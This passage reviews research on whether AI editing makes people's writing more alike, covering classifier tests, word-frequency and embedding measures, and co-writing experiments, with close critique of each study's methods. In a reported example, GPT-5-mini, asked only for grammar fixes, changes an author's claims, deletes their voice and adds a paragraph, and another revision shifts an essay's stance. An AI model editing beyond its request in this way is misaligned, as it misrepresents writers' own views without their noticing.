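The measure of success is F1, which combines precision and recall. Suppose a classifier gets speeches by 50 women and 50 men, labels 40 of the speakers as women, and is right about 30 of them. Its precision for women is 30/40, or 0.75, and its recall is 30/50, or 0.6. F1 is 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall), which gives 0.67 for women. The same calculation gives 0.73 for men, and the average of the two is 0.70, close to the real score for gender.

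| Trait | F1 on originals | F1 on rewrites | F1 by chance | Share of lead over chance lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |
| Party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |

The classifiers lost about 0.06 in F1 on average. Because they weren't much better than chance to begin with, that loss was between a third and a half of their lead over guessing for most traits, and nearly all of it for age.

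The averages for all six traits stayed above chance, but within those averages, the classifiers' score for predicting how much authors valued fairness fell to 0.521, just below the 0.528 expected by chance. Their score for predicting how much authors valued caring for others rose from 0.619 to 0.648. Sourati and colleagues suggest that tuning models to be helpful and harmless may preserve or strengthen the language of care, though they didn't test this.

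Part of the loss may come from keeping only the classifiers that beat chance on the originals. Some of them will have done so partly by luck, which won't fully carry over to the rewrites.

A more basic problem is that the classifiers had learned only from unedited prose, so they could fail on edited prose even if the writers hadn't become more alike. Suppose a classifier has learned that people who use more than 2.5 contractions per 100 words are usually young. The editor that removes one contraction per 100 words lowers Priya's rate from 3 to 2, so the classifier now labels her as older. But Felix's rate also drops, from 1 to 0, so the gap between them is still 2. A classifier trained on edited pages could learn a lower threshold and tell them apart again. Sourati and colleagues don't report training any classifiers on the rewrites, so it isn't clear how much of the information was lost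 and how much was still there in a changed form.

The classifiers' errors were lopsided, which suggests that the models had shifted many of the clues about authors rather than erased them. If the clues had been erased, the wrong guesses should have gone both ways about equally. After the speeches were rewritten, the classifiers were more likely to label speakers as older, male and Democratic. They also tended to rate authors as less empathetic and less extraverted than they were, with stronger moral concerns. The shifts towards "Democrat" (d = 1.35) and "older" (d = 1.09) were the largest of these, but they don't show that the models write like older people or Democrats. The speeches date from the 43rd Congress to the 114th, roughly 1873 to 2017, and modernizing the language of an old speech could change a classifier's guess for reasons unrelated to the speaker's politics.

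These effect sizes and their tiny p-values are also calculated across repeated training runs of the classifiers, not across separate people. The test for empathy uses 6,557 pairs of scores, all from essays by the same 57 authors. It shows that the result is stable when the training is repeated, but it is much weaker evidence that the result would hold for 57 other people.

Polishing that changes texts without making them more alike can still do harm if whoever judges them is used to unedited prose. *LLM Polishing as Dynamic Range Compression of Social Signals* (2026) is about the classifiers that online platforms use to spot hostile or distressed messages. In one example, a small Llama model polishes a message that says "some drunk moron will start another one soon". The polished version leaves out the insult and only predicts another incident. For two messages polished in this way, the scores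 from a classifier trained on human text fell from 0.33 to 0.04 and from 0.93 to 0.01, and a human moderator might well misjudge the polished messages too.

### Which clues survived

To find out why the classifiers did worse, Sourati and colleagues looked at links between particular kinds of words and particular traits. In the original texts, for example, people who scored higher on neuroticism used more negative emotion words (r = 0.190). This correlation barely changed after GPT-3.5 rephrased the essays (r = 0.199). The link between religious words and valuing purity was also nearly the same (0.206 before, 0.211 after). Women in Congress used more social words than men in both the original texts and the rewrites.

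Sourati and colleagues report that other links disappeared, but they count a link as lost when its correlation is no longer statistically significant, which is a poor test of whether it changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, and the one between loyalty and words about friends fell from 0.075 to 0.060. Both were barely detectable before the rewriting, so a very small drop was enough to make them non-significant. They conclude that models selectively erode some markers of identity and spare others, but for these two links the data are equally consistent with no erosion.

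The evidence is better for a few other links. Students who scored higher on openness used more long words (r = 0.089), and GPT-3.5's rephrasing reduced this correlation to about zero, as you would expect if the model gives everyone longer words. But the result depended on the model and the prompt, since the correlation remained significant after Gemini's grammar rewrite. The gender difference in negative emotion words also shrank, from d = 0.25 to 0.09. All the links in this part of the study were weak to start with, so a reader couldn't learn much about an individual author from any of them.

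### Newer models and a missing comparison

The three models date from between 2022 and 2024, and people who polish their prose today mostly use much stronger ones. There is some evidence that newer models have a similar effect. *Voice Under Revision* concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and especially Gemini 3.1 Pro pull personal narratives strongly towards a common profile, while GPT-5.4 preserves more of each original. That study measured different features on different texts, so it is not a replication.

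Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, give a reason to doubt that the complexity score is the best measure of editing's effects. Across eight models and five kinds of text, they found that text written entirely by models differs from human writing in a consistent way, chiefly in entropy and lexical diversity. Edited text didn't share this pattern. The clearest sign of editing was lexical density, the proportion of content words as opposed to function words. The complexity score consists mostly of entropy and lexical diversity and doesn't include lexical density. Shan and colleagues measured how well such features separate edited from unedited text, which is a matter of shift rather than spread. But if editing mainly affects lexical density, the largest changes in spread might also be in lexical density, and Sourati and colleagues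 would have missed them.

They also did not have a human editor revise the same stories and abstracts. A copy-editor who applied one house style to a thousand texts would probably make them more alike too, so without that comparison we cannot tell how much of the fall in variance is specific to language models.

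## The same essays revised by their authors and by AI

In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays that people had drafted and then revised themselves, had three models revise the same first drafts, and compared the results. They published the study in March 2026 and have since revised it.

The essays come from *ArgRewrite V.2* (Kashefi, Afrin and colleagues, 2022), a collection for studying how people revise. Kashefi and colleagues recruited 86 people at two universities in Pittsburgh, most of them students. Everyone read the same article on the pros and cons of self-driving cars, then wrote an opinion piece for or against them, as if for a local newspaper. A few days later an expert sent each writer comments on the draft's strengths and weaknesses, and the writer revised it. The average essay grew from 516 words to 568. Abdulhai and colleagues date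 the essays to 2021, before ChatGPT, so the writers probably didn't use a chatbot to revise.

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, all smaller and cheaper than their makers' best models. Each revised the drafts both with and without the expert's comments.

This design shows what the writers themselves did with the same advice, but not what a human editor would have done. Writers revising their own work will mostly keep their own voice, while a copy-editor might change a good deal. Some of the gap between the writers' revisions and the models' may therefore come from having someone else do the revising.

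### Five requests

Abdulhai and colleagues gave the models five instructions:

- General: "Revise the essay."
- Minimal: "Rewrite this essay and keep to a similar word count."
- Grammar: "Revise this essay for grammar."
- Completion: treat the draft as only the first paragraph, and finish the essay.
- Expansion: develop the draft's ideas in more detail and depth.

The "minimal" instruction is misleadingly named. It limits the length but otherwise calls for a rewrite, so a model could replace every sentence and still follow it. Only the grammar instruction calls for light editing.

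Completion and expansion changed the content a lot, which is unsurprising because both require new material. Completion is also an odd test, because the models apparently saw more than a first paragraph. In one published example, GPT-5-mini's completion reproduces two quotations from an insurance website that appear much later in the author's draft.

### How much of the vocabulary changed

To measure how far each revision departed from the draft's vocabulary, Abdulhai and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), which compares the word frequencies of two texts. Let pᵢ be word i's share of all the words in the draft, qᵢ its share in the revision, and mᵢ the average of the two. Then

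JSD = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

Suppose an editor changes "cars are very safe" to "vehicles are very safe". The other three words have the same share in both versions, so they add nothing. "Cars" has a share of 1/4 in the draft and an average share of 1/8 across the two versions, so it adds ½ × ¼ × log₂ 2 = 1/8. "Vehicles" adds another 1/8, so the JSD is 1/4. If an editor replaces every instance of some words with words that don't appear in the draft, the JSD equals the proportion of the text replaced. It is 0 for texts with identical word frequencies and 1 for texts with no words in common. Word order doesn't affect it.

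The writers' own revisions mostly scored between 0.2 and 0.3. Claude's general revisions using the expert's comments averaged 0.476. GPT-5-mini's general revisions scored nearly three times as high as the writers' own, and many scored above 0.7.

Despite its name, the minimal instruction with the expert's comments had a larger average effect than completion for all three models (0.570 against 0.441 for Claude, 0.576 against 0.460 for Gemini, and 0.616 against 0.573 for GPT-5-mini). Claude's average was also higher than its average for general revision. When asked to rewrite at the same length, a model apparently replaces the author's words, whereas when asked for more text, it can keep some of them and add its own.

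It isn't clear from these scores how much of the text changed. The charts label the averages "mean distance", and the Jensen–Shannon distance is usually the square root of the divergence. If the scores are square roots, Claude's 0.476 corresponds to replacing about 23% of the words, and the authors' 0.2 to 0.3 to replacing between 4% and 9%. If they aren't, the figures are about 48% for Claude and 20% to 30% for the authors. The lower figures seem more plausible, because in the published examples the authors kept most of their sentences word for word. On either reading, the models changed more than the authors did.

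### Fewer pronouns, more adjectives

The models also changed the mix of parts of speech. In their general revisions, the frequency of pronouns fell by 40–60% and that of determiners (words such as "the" and "this") by 25–50%, while adjectives rose by 57–90%. The minimal instruction had nearly as strong an effect, with pronouns down by 31–56% and adjectives up by 40–87%. When the authors revised their own essays, no part of speech typically changed by more than 5%.

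These changes are easier to connect with voice than a JSD score is. An essay that loses half its pronouns has probably lost many uses of "I", "my" or "you", and it will read as more formal and less personal. Abdulhai and colleagues describe the revisions in this way.

The researchers also counted words that a standard lexicon associates with emotions. In the general revisions, words with positive associations became 37–54% more frequent, words associated with trust 17–53%, and words with negative associations 24–38%. In the authors' own revisions, these frequencies again changed by less than about 5%. The edits that made the prose more formal could partly explain why it also scored as more emotional. If an editor removes pronouns and determiners and adds nouns and adjectives, more of the remaining words are of the kind that appears in an emotion lexicon. A lexicon count also ignores context,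 so an essay can score higher for trust because it discusses safety in more detail, even if it sounds no warmer.

### What happened when the request was only for grammar

One essay in the collection argues that self-driving cars would end distracted driving. Its author writes that the main cause of traffic deaths "are - you guessed it - distracted driving". GPT-5-mini's grammar edit correctly changes "are" to "is", but it also deletes "you guessed it", which is probably the most recognizable bit of the author's voice in the paragraph. The edit also changes the claim, making distraction the main cause of "many of" these incidents.

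GPT-5-mini changes the author's prediction that car insurance may fade away into a claim that premiums would probably change. It replaces the author's hope that traffic incidents could cease altogether with an expectation that they will become fewer and less severe. The new claims are arguably better, but they aren't the author's, and neither change corrects a grammatical error. GPT-5-mini also adds a new closing paragraph, preceded by worries about hacking, legal liability and lost jobs.

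The author's own second draft keeps both "you guessed it" and the "are". The authors were responding to an expert's comments, which were mostly about things like the argument and its organization, so they weren't doing a grammar edit. This author added a passage about why some people oppose self-driving cars, and GPT-5-mini's grammar edit also adds material on that point. The most likely explanation is that the model had the expert's comments too and followed them, although the instruction mentioned only grammar.

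The full set of essays shows the same pattern. Abdulhai and colleagues used embeddings to estimate how much each revision changed an essay's meaning. With one of Google's embeddings, GPT-5-mini's grammar edits produced a shift of 0.013 without the expert's comments and 0.042 with them. Gemini's figures were 0.012 and 0.033. The largest drops in the use of any part of speech were roughly 10% without the comments and roughly 40% with them.

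Without the comments, grammar edits were also much lighter than minimal ones. On a second embedding, called MiniLM, the shift for GPT-5-mini was 0.051 for grammar and 0.240 for minimal. For Gemini it was 0.039 and 0.347. (With the comments, the minimal instruction moved Claude's essays slightly further than the expansion instruction did, 0.225 against 0.199.)

Abdulhai and colleagues emphasize that models alter meaning even when asked only for grammar edits. That fairly describes the example, but the model also received a page of advice about the argument, so its instructions were mixed. Someone who pastes in an essay and asks only for grammar fixes should expect a smaller change, though probably still more than corrected errors. Researchers would need a human copy-editor's corrections of the same 86 drafts to find out how much of that change is excessive.

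### When the argument changes

Another essay opens with a crash that injured friends of the author's roommate. The first draft weighs the benefits and risks of self-driving cars and ends warily, with the author saying they wouldn't buy one. After reading the expert's comments, the author took a firmer position, writing that "we should not popularize self-driven cars". GPT-5-mini's general revision of the same draft instead reads "I support the continued development and careful integration of self-driving technology", though it still says the author wouldn't buy a self-driving car now. It also attributes the crash partly to "impaired driving judgment", although the draft says only that the road was windy and slippery.

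This is a serious editing error because the writer may not notice it. Nora would probably spot a word she never uses, but she might miss that a paragraph now commits her to a slightly different opinion, especially if the paragraph is well written.

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that the models moved a variety of essays toward supporting self-driving cars. Their evidence from the 86 essays is qualitative, so it's hard to tell how often this happened. It didn't happen every time. A third author argues that the cars are dangerous, expensive and easy to hack, and GPT-5-mini kept the opposition to replacing human drivers in all five of its revisions, although some are more measured than the draft.

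### A common direction

The study's most striking evidence of homogenization is its plots of the embeddings, which show each essay as an arrow from its first draft to its revision. The arrows for the authors' own revisions are short and point in many directions, while the arrows for the models' general revisions are long, and most point the same way. Abdulhai and colleagues found this pattern with both embeddings.

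Arrows that point the same way are evidence of a shared shift, but the essays may or may not have converged. If a model moved every essay the same distance to the right, the arrows would be parallel, but no two essays would end up closer together. Moving every essay halfway to a distant target would produce nearly the same arrows, but would halve the gaps between essays. Distinguishing these cases requires measuring the distances between essays by different people.

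It would be best to measure those distances with the full embeddings, which have hundreds of dimensions. Abdulhai and colleagues' plots show only two, which they found with principal component analysis, a method that finds the directions in which a set of points varies most. If the analysis included the models' revisions, those two directions may well be the ones that best separate revisions from drafts. The plots would then emphasize what the revisions have in common and hide other differences among them.

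The word frequencies avoid this problem, since JSD uses the whole vocabulary and needs no projection. They confirm that the models changed the essays much more than the authors did. But each score compares a revision with its own draft, so it measures only how much that essay changed. Comparing revisions of different authors' essays would measure how much they differ from each other, and could show whether, as Abdulhai and colleagues put it, a model's preferred vocabulary overwrites each writer's "unique lexical fingerprint".

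Both embeddings also respond mainly to meaning. Two revisions could move closer together because both discuss government regulation, even if one is chatty and the other stiff. Some convergence of this kind seems to have occurred. Neither the author whose essay opens with the crash nor the author who wanted self-driving cars to end distracted driving mentioned hacking or legal liability in the first draft. GPT-5-mini's expansions of the two essays both discuss these subjects and recommend rigorous testing and better regulation. Two essays can't establish a trend, but they illustrate how a model can make writers' essays more alike by adding the same ideas.

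That effect might be much weaker on a more varied set of texts. All 86 authors wrote about the same topic after reading the same article, which makes their essays easy to compare but also lets a model add the same points to each. If Nora writes about sailing and Felix about chess, a model is unlikely to add a paragraph on cybersecurity to both. It might still remove their pronouns and add adjectives, so the findings on parts of speech are more likely to apply to other topics than the findings on meaning.

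### People who chose how much help to take

Abdulhai and colleagues also ran an experiment with 100 people, who each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They assigned 45 people to write without a model and gave the other 55 GPT-4o-mini to use as much or as little as they liked.

Many of the 55 writers hardly used the model. Before analyzing the results, Abdulhai and colleagues divided all 55 into light users, who had ignored the model or asked it only for information or advice, and heavy users, who had relied on it to produce much of the essay. The reported statistics imply about 26 heavy users.

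Compared with people who had no model, heavy users said their essays were less creative (p = 0.04) and much less in their own voice (p < 0.001). The published test statistics correspond to a d of about 0.5 for creativity and 1.4 for voice.

 

Heavy users were nevertheless about as satisfied with the result as people who had written unaided. They used about half as many pronouns, and GPT-4o judged 69% more of their essays to be neutral on the question. This increase is relative, so if 30% of the unaided essays were neutral, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would be.

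Access to the model was assigned at random, but the people with access decided how much to use it, so the comparison with heavy users isn't randomized. Someone with no strong opinion about money might be more likely to rely heavily on the model, and also more likely to write a neutral essay without it. Comparing all 55 people with access to all 45 without would be randomized and therefore fairer, but it would dilute any effect of heavy use, because about half of the 55 were light users.

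Selection alone is unlikely to explain why heavy users rated their own essays so much lower for voice, though the groups are small. If heavy use had no effect and the heavy users were simply people who never feel that their essays sound like them, random assignment should have put a similar share of such people in the group without a model. The light users, with those people removed, should then have rated their essays more than a standard deviation higher for voice than that group did, but the two groups' ratings were similar. The ratings may still partly reflect people's knowledge of who wrote the sentences rather than how the sentences sound.

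*How LLMs Distort & Transform Our Language*, a conference abstract from the same project, reports similar findings on creativity and voice from a study of 50 users. If the researchers enlarged that study to 100 users after seeing the first results, the final p-values are somewhat too low. This would matter little for voice, but the creativity result is close enough to the usual 0.05 threshold that it could lose significance.

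The published examples suggest that heavy users mostly asked for new text. One asked for an introduction, then a paragraph on financial stress, then one on research about extreme wealth, and assembled the essay from the answers. One light user submitted a finished draft, received praise and some further thoughts, and submitted the same draft again unchanged.

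## Co-writing experiments in which convergence weakened, vanished or reversed

In some experiments, researchers sent finished drafts to a model, which did all the rewriting, and nobody could reject a change. Other experiments varied the model or the request, or let people work with a model as they wrote, and convergence was weak or absent in several of these. Some of these results concern ideas or structure, though, and provide little evidence about style.

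### Suggestions from a base model

Padmakumar and He reported an early exception in 2023. They hired 38 American freelancers experienced in writing or copy-editing. In each session, a freelancer wrote three essays of about 300 words, each on a different question, such as whether colleges should pay their athletes. The freelancer wrote one essay unaided, one with suggestions from GPT-3, a base model, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned on human feedback. Each condition had 100 essays, ten on each of ten questions. Writers had to ask for suggestions at least five times per aided essay. They accepted about 70% of suggestions from each model, so they weren't simply ignoring GPT-3.

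Padmakumar and He computed each essay's average similarity to the other essays on the same question. One of their measures, Rouge-L, is based on the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order. It averaged 0.150 for unaided essays, 0.152 with GPT-3 and 0.162 with InstructGPT. They also had a model summarize each essay as a list of points, then grouped nearly identical points. At one of the four settings they tried, 94% of the points in the unaided essays were distinct, compared with 93% with GPT-3 and 88% with InstructGPT. InstructGPT had a significant effect on both measures, while GPT-3 had no significant effect on either.

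These are measures of ideas and shared phrases. Many of the shared phrases came from the essay questions. For example, "to focus on animal welfare" appeared 11 times in the InstructGPT essays. As with the essays on self-driving cars, the effect might be weaker if each person wrote about a different topic.

The closest thing to a measure of style was a count of distinct sequences of parts of speech, such as determiner–adjective–noun. The base model, GPT-3, showed no advantage. The unaided essays contained 487 distinct sequences of two, compared with 437 for essays written with GPT-3 and 426 for those written with InstructGPT. For sequences of five, the GPT-3 essays were the least varied, with 2,338, compared with 2,414 for InstructGPT and 2,423 for the unaided essays. These differences are small, but they give no reason to think that a base model preserves grammatical variety.

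The similarity results are also less certain than their p-values indicate. Padmakumar and He used a t-test that treats each essay's average similarity as an independent observation, even though each pair's similarity counts toward two of those averages. Their result for distinct points is more reliable because they tested it by shuffling whole essays between conditions. GPT-3 may have had an effect too small for the experiment to detect. On three of the four similarity measures, its estimated effect was between a fifth and a third of InstructGPT's.

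InstructGPT's five suggestions for any one request were more alike than GPT-3's (0.20 against 0.11 on Rouge-L), but this doesn't show that preference tuning causes convergence, because OpenAI had also tuned InstructGPT on example answers. Experiments that follow a model through its training can separate the two effects, and they suggest that the effects vary between models. Of the two versions of Olmo 3 that Karouzos and colleagues compared, the one that lost less variety during tuning on example answers lost more in the preference tuning that followed. For fiction, there is more specific evidence that preference data is responsible. *Narrative Flattening* (2026), which tracks one model's stories across four stages of training, cites work by Hamilton and Mimno that traces the stock names, settings and professions in models' stories to preference data rather than pretraining text.

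Base models don't give writers much of an alternative, because they continue a text but can't be relied on to polish it when asked.

### One set of essays, three requests

The request can matter as well as the model. Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, took 1,375 student essays on two topics, car-free cities and the US Electoral College, and had GPT-5-mini rewrite each one under three prompts:

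- The minimal prompt asked it to improve the essay and keep the same topic and general direction.
- The structural prompt asked it to strengthen the argument, add counterarguments and rebuttals, and make the paragraphs more coherent, while keeping the student's perspective.
- The delegative prompt asked it to rewrite the essay "in your own way".

GPT-5-mini also wrote 1,375 essays from the instructions and source materials alone, bringing the total to 6,875. No students took part in the rewriting. The researchers simulated assistance by sending each essay to the model once, so the experiment didn't test what happens when people go back and forth with a model or reject its changes. The experiment's minimal prompt resembles an ordinary request for polishing.

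Its method of measurement sets it apart. GPT-5 scored every essay three times, from 1 to 5, on five aspects of structure, and the researchers compared the variance of the averaged scores. The table shows how the variance changed from the students' originals.

| Aspect of structure | Minimal | Structural | Delegative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cohesion (logical links within and between paragraphs) | −78% | −68% | −69% |
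| Originality of organization | −36% | −29% | −52% |
| Depth of argument | −47% | +89% | −52% |
| Range of viewpoints | +30% | +4% | +46% |
| Movement between abstract and concrete | +36% | +41% | +31% |

The narrowing of cohesion scores is the clearest example so far of texts moving to a shared target. Inoshita and colleagues split the original essays into three groups by cohesion score. The groups averaged 2.09, 2.92 and 3.49 before the minimal rewrite and 4.07, 4.09 and 4.12 after it, so the gap between the top and bottom groups shrank from 1.40 to 0.05. In the rule x(t+1) = m + a(x(t) − m), this corresponds to a target m of about 4.1 and an a of about 0.04, so a second pass would have almost no gap left to remove. The rewritten essays' scores still varied somewhat (standard deviation 0.22, down from 0.47), but hardly any of that variation can have come from differences between the students'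 drafts. The model or GPT-5's scoring must have introduced the rest.

Part of the collapse may come from the rating scale. GPT-5 may give most texts the same rating, as GPT-4o did in Cho and colleagues' experiment. For example, it might give a 4 to almost any essay with clear paragraphs and connectives, even where a teacher would see differences.

The scale is a bigger problem for the result that Inoshita and colleagues emphasize most, the reversal on depth of argument. They argue that a vague prompt lets the model apply its own template, whereas specific instructions force it to respond to each student's essay. They therefore conclude that homogenization depends on how people use AI and is not intrinsic to it.

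The higher variance could also come from scoring in whole numbers. If nearly every essay gets a 3, the average is close to 3 and the variance is tiny. If the essays then improve a little and a third of them get a 4, the average rises to 3.33 and the variance jumps, even if the essays are no more different from each other than before. The actual scores fit this pattern. The averages were 3.04 under the minimal prompt and 3.05 under the delegative prompt, with standard deviations of 0.20 and 0.19. Under the structural prompt, the average was 3.36 and the standard deviation 0.37. The essays GPT-5-mini wrote without a student's draft had a similar average, 3.37, and standard deviation, 0.35, so the extra variance evidently doesn't depend on having students' drafts. A better test would be whether the students with the deepest arguments still had the deepest ones after revision.

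The wider range of viewpoints is harder to explain away like this, but the students averaged only 1.62, close to the bottom of the scale, which left little room for variation below the average. The effect also appeared mainly in the essays on the Electoral College and was close to zero in those on car-free cities. The variance in movement between abstract and concrete rose for car-free cities but fell for the Electoral College.

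The safest reading is that one kind of revision can make essays much more alike in some respects than in others. The study did not score wording, so its results would not show whether an essay that gained a deeper argument also lost all its contractions.

### Rewards for originality

Most people in writing experiments have little reason to care whether their text resembles anyone else's, but Jo and Raghavan (2026) gave some participants a reason in *Incentives shape how humans co-create with generative AI*. In the first study, 200 people wrote short stories of 250 to 350 words. In the second, 400 people wrote product pitches of 100 to 125 words for a gadget with features such as a 5x zoom and a two-hour battery. Half the participants in each study had to use GPT-5-mini at least once through a chat window.

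Jo and Raghavan also randomized the promised reward. They told half the writers that bonuses would depend on originality, and the other half that bonuses would depend on technical quality. For the stories, the originality group competed for bonuses of $2 to $7, which would go to the most original quarter. In the quality group, any story graded A would earn $2.50 and any graded B would earn $1. The groups therefore differed in whether writers competed and how much they could win, as well as in what was rewarded.

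The table shows how much more alike the texts were when people had the model than when they didn't. The first row uses MiniLM, an embedding that mostly captures meaning. The other rows use two style embeddings, Wegmann's model and STAR, which was trained on social media posts.

| Extra similarity with AI | Stories, quality | Stories, originality | Pitches, quality | Pitches, originality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
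| Meaning (MiniLM) | 0.062 | 0.043 | 0.117 | 0.030 |
| Style (Wegmann's model) | 0.164 | −0.033 | 0.202 | 0.186 |
| Style (STAR) | 0.067 | 0.059 | 0.072 | 0.052 |

Access to the model raised the pitches' similarity in meaning by 0.117 when people were writing for quality, but by only 0.030 when they were writing for originality. Jo and Raghavan estimate that the originality reward offset 74% of the convergence, give or take 35 percentage points. Without the model, the reward barely changed similarity in meaning.

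For style, however, the estimated offset for the pitches was 8% on Wegmann's model, with a margin of error of 79 percentage points. Pitches written with AI were clearly more alike in style under both rewards. People wrote in slightly more varied styles when competing on originality, but the increase was about the same with and without AI, so the reward seems to have done little to reduce AI's effect on style.

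The results for stories are weaker. An earlier version of the paper used the same kind of t-test as Padmakumar and He and reported that the originality reward significantly increased diversity among people with AI. The current version uses a method that accounts for the overlap between pairs, and the difference is no longer significant at the 5% level on any of the twelve measures.

Most people with access to the model got at least one complete draft from it (91% requested one for their story, and 83% obtained one for their pitch). The experiment is therefore closer to people editing AI drafts than to AI polishing their writing. Much of the variety came from what people did with the first drafts, which were far more alike than the final texts. In the pitches, writers aiming for quality kept 68% of the drafts' extra similarity of meaning, compared with 19% for those aiming for originality.

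Jo and Raghavan also measured how much of each final text came word for word from the model, split people at the median, and compared each half with unaided writers. Among the stories, the half who copied less were barely more alike in style than unaided writers on STAR (by 0.004 in the originality group and 0.017 in the quality group), while the half who copied more were more alike by 0.118 and 0.112. This comparison isn't randomized, because people chose how much to copy, and those who kept the model's sentences may have had less distinctive styles to begin with. But copying is the most obvious way for a model's style to get into a text. If copying does explain the difference, polishing is likely to make writers more alike, because a person who accepts a full rewrite adopts nearly all of the model's wording.

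### One assistant or two

Another possible remedy is to give each writer more than one source of advice. Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026), in *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, asked people to write an argumentative piece and a creative one, with about five minutes for each. Some had no assistant, some had a single general assistant (either GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.6), and the rest had both models in different roles. On the argumentative piece, for instance, one model raised counterarguments while the other looked at logic and evidence. The assistants commented on the text in messages of up to 50 words and did not rewrite it.

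To compare ideas, the researchers had a model extract three to five main points from each piece, then used an embedding to measure how similar the points were between different writers on the same prompt. Average similarity was 0.735 without an assistant, 0.748 with one and 0.737 with two. The rise with one assistant was significant (p = 0.033), while the average with two was nearly the same as without any (p = 0.95).

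That doesn't establish that two assistants are better than one, because the direct comparison between them found a difference of only 0.011 (p = 0.065). Kumar and colleagues also changed both the number of models and their roles, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Variety of models is perhaps the less likely explanation, since the writers with a single assistant were already divided between GPT-5.2 and Claude.

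People with two assistants may also have taken less of the advice, which would limit how much the assistants could make their ideas converge. They felt overwhelmed or confused more often than people with one assistant, and one complained that suggestions kept popping up and breaking their concentration. Pieces written with two assistants improved slightly less than those written with one, though the difference wasn't significant.

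The sample is another weakness, because only 247 of the 419 people recruited produced two usable pieces. The researchers suspect that many of the others were automated accounts. If the assistants affected who passed the checks, the three groups may no longer be comparable.

### Ideas and wording can move separately

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to invent metaphors and briefly explain them. One group worked alone. A second could take both the metaphor and the explanation from a model. A third had to invent the metaphor first and got help only with the explanation. Dong and Yakura measured the same pieces of writing with and without the part a model had helped to word.

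The researchers measured how close each metaphor was to the centre of all the others on the same topic. Taking ideas from the model clearly raised this similarity, by 0.036. Help with the explanation alone raised it by 0.007, which is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.52). When the comparison included the explanations, however, the increase for people who had only this help was 0.046 (p < 0.001), at least as large as for those who took ideas from the model. Comparing only the metaphors would therefore have missed the convergence in this group.

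Dong and Yakura infer that the model left people's ideas varied but pushed their expression towards a common style. That is plausible, but their embedding responds to meaning as well as style, and the model could have supplied similar reasons in its explanations as well as similar phrasing. Either way, convergence showed up in the part of the text that the model had worked on. (Later experiments take this further, among them *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026), which places a person at different stages of an otherwise automated chain.)

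Most of the exceptions are therefore compatible with the polishing studies. Sourati and colleagues found less variance in a score based largely on how much texts repeat their words. Kumar and colleagues compared the points people made, and Inoshita and colleagues compared the structure of arguments, so neither result shows whether wording converged. Where the measures overlap, the results mostly agree. Inoshita and colleagues' minimal prompt reduced variance in three of five aspects of structure, and the pitches in Jo and Raghavan's study converged in style whatever the reward.

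The best candidate for real evidence against convergence is the set of stories that people tried to make original. The stories written with AI were no more alike in style than those written without it when measured with Wegmann's model. But the same stories did converge when measured with STAR, and the people using AI had spent about 20 minutes reworking or rejecting its output.

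## Asking the model to preserve the author's voice

People who don't want to spend 20 minutes reworking an AI edit can ask the model to keep their voice. Tom van Nuenen of the University of California, Berkeley, tested one such request in *Voice Under Revision*. The request made three models change people's stories less on average, but the edited stories were no more different from one another than those edited without it. With one of the models, they were more alike.

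Van Nuenen took 300 first-person stories from a collection that other researchers had compiled to study empathy. Some are transcripts of spoken oral histories, some are written recollections, and others are posts from Reddit and Facebook. In March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each rewrote every story under three prompts, for a total of 2,700 rewrites:

- Generic: "Please improve the following story while preserving its meaning."
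- Voice: "Please improve the following story while preserving the author's voice and emotional tone."
- Rewrite: "Please rewrite the following story."

### How far the stories moved

Van Nuenen calculated Cohen's d for the change in each of 13 style markers from originals to rewrites. The table gives the average size of these effects, ignoring direction.

| Model | Generic | Voice | Reduction from generic to voice | Rewrite |
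| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.60 | 0.37 | 38% | 0.78 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.29 | 0.93 | 28% | 1.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.45 | 0.97 | 33% | 1.57 |
| Average | 1.11 | 0.76 | 32% | 1.16 |

The voice instruction reduced the shift with all three models, but the remaining shift of 0.76 is close to the conventional threshold for a large effect. The choice of model mattered more than the instruction. GPT-5.4 changed the stories less without the instruction (0.60) than Claude or Gemini did with it (0.93 and 0.97). A bare request to rewrite had about the same average effect as the generic prompt, so the word "improve" doesn't seem to cause the shift.

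The 32% fall in average d doesn't mean that the instruction preserved a third of a writer's voice. The average mixes effect sizes based on two different standard deviations. It also counts all 13 markers equally, although at least four of them mostly measure how much a text repeats its words. A model that stopped making people's vocabulary more varied would have a much lower average d, even if it still deleted all their contractions.

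Under the generic prompt, commas rose from about 8 to 13 per story, and the share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%.

### Which habits the instruction protected

The voice instruction reduced the effects on some markers much more than on others. The effects on emotion words and word length fell by about 55%, while those on first-person pronouns and the proportion of function words fell by only 10–15%. Lexical diversity, measured by MTLD, still rose by 35%, compared with 53% under the generic prompt. Contractions no longer declined on average, and GPT-5.4 and Claude added a few.

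Van Nuenen suggests that an instruction to preserve the author's voice is better at limiting what a model adds than at protecting what it would remove. The results for emotion words, which models tend to add, and pronouns, which they tend to delete, fit that pattern. But models usually delete contractions too, and the instruction largely stopped that.

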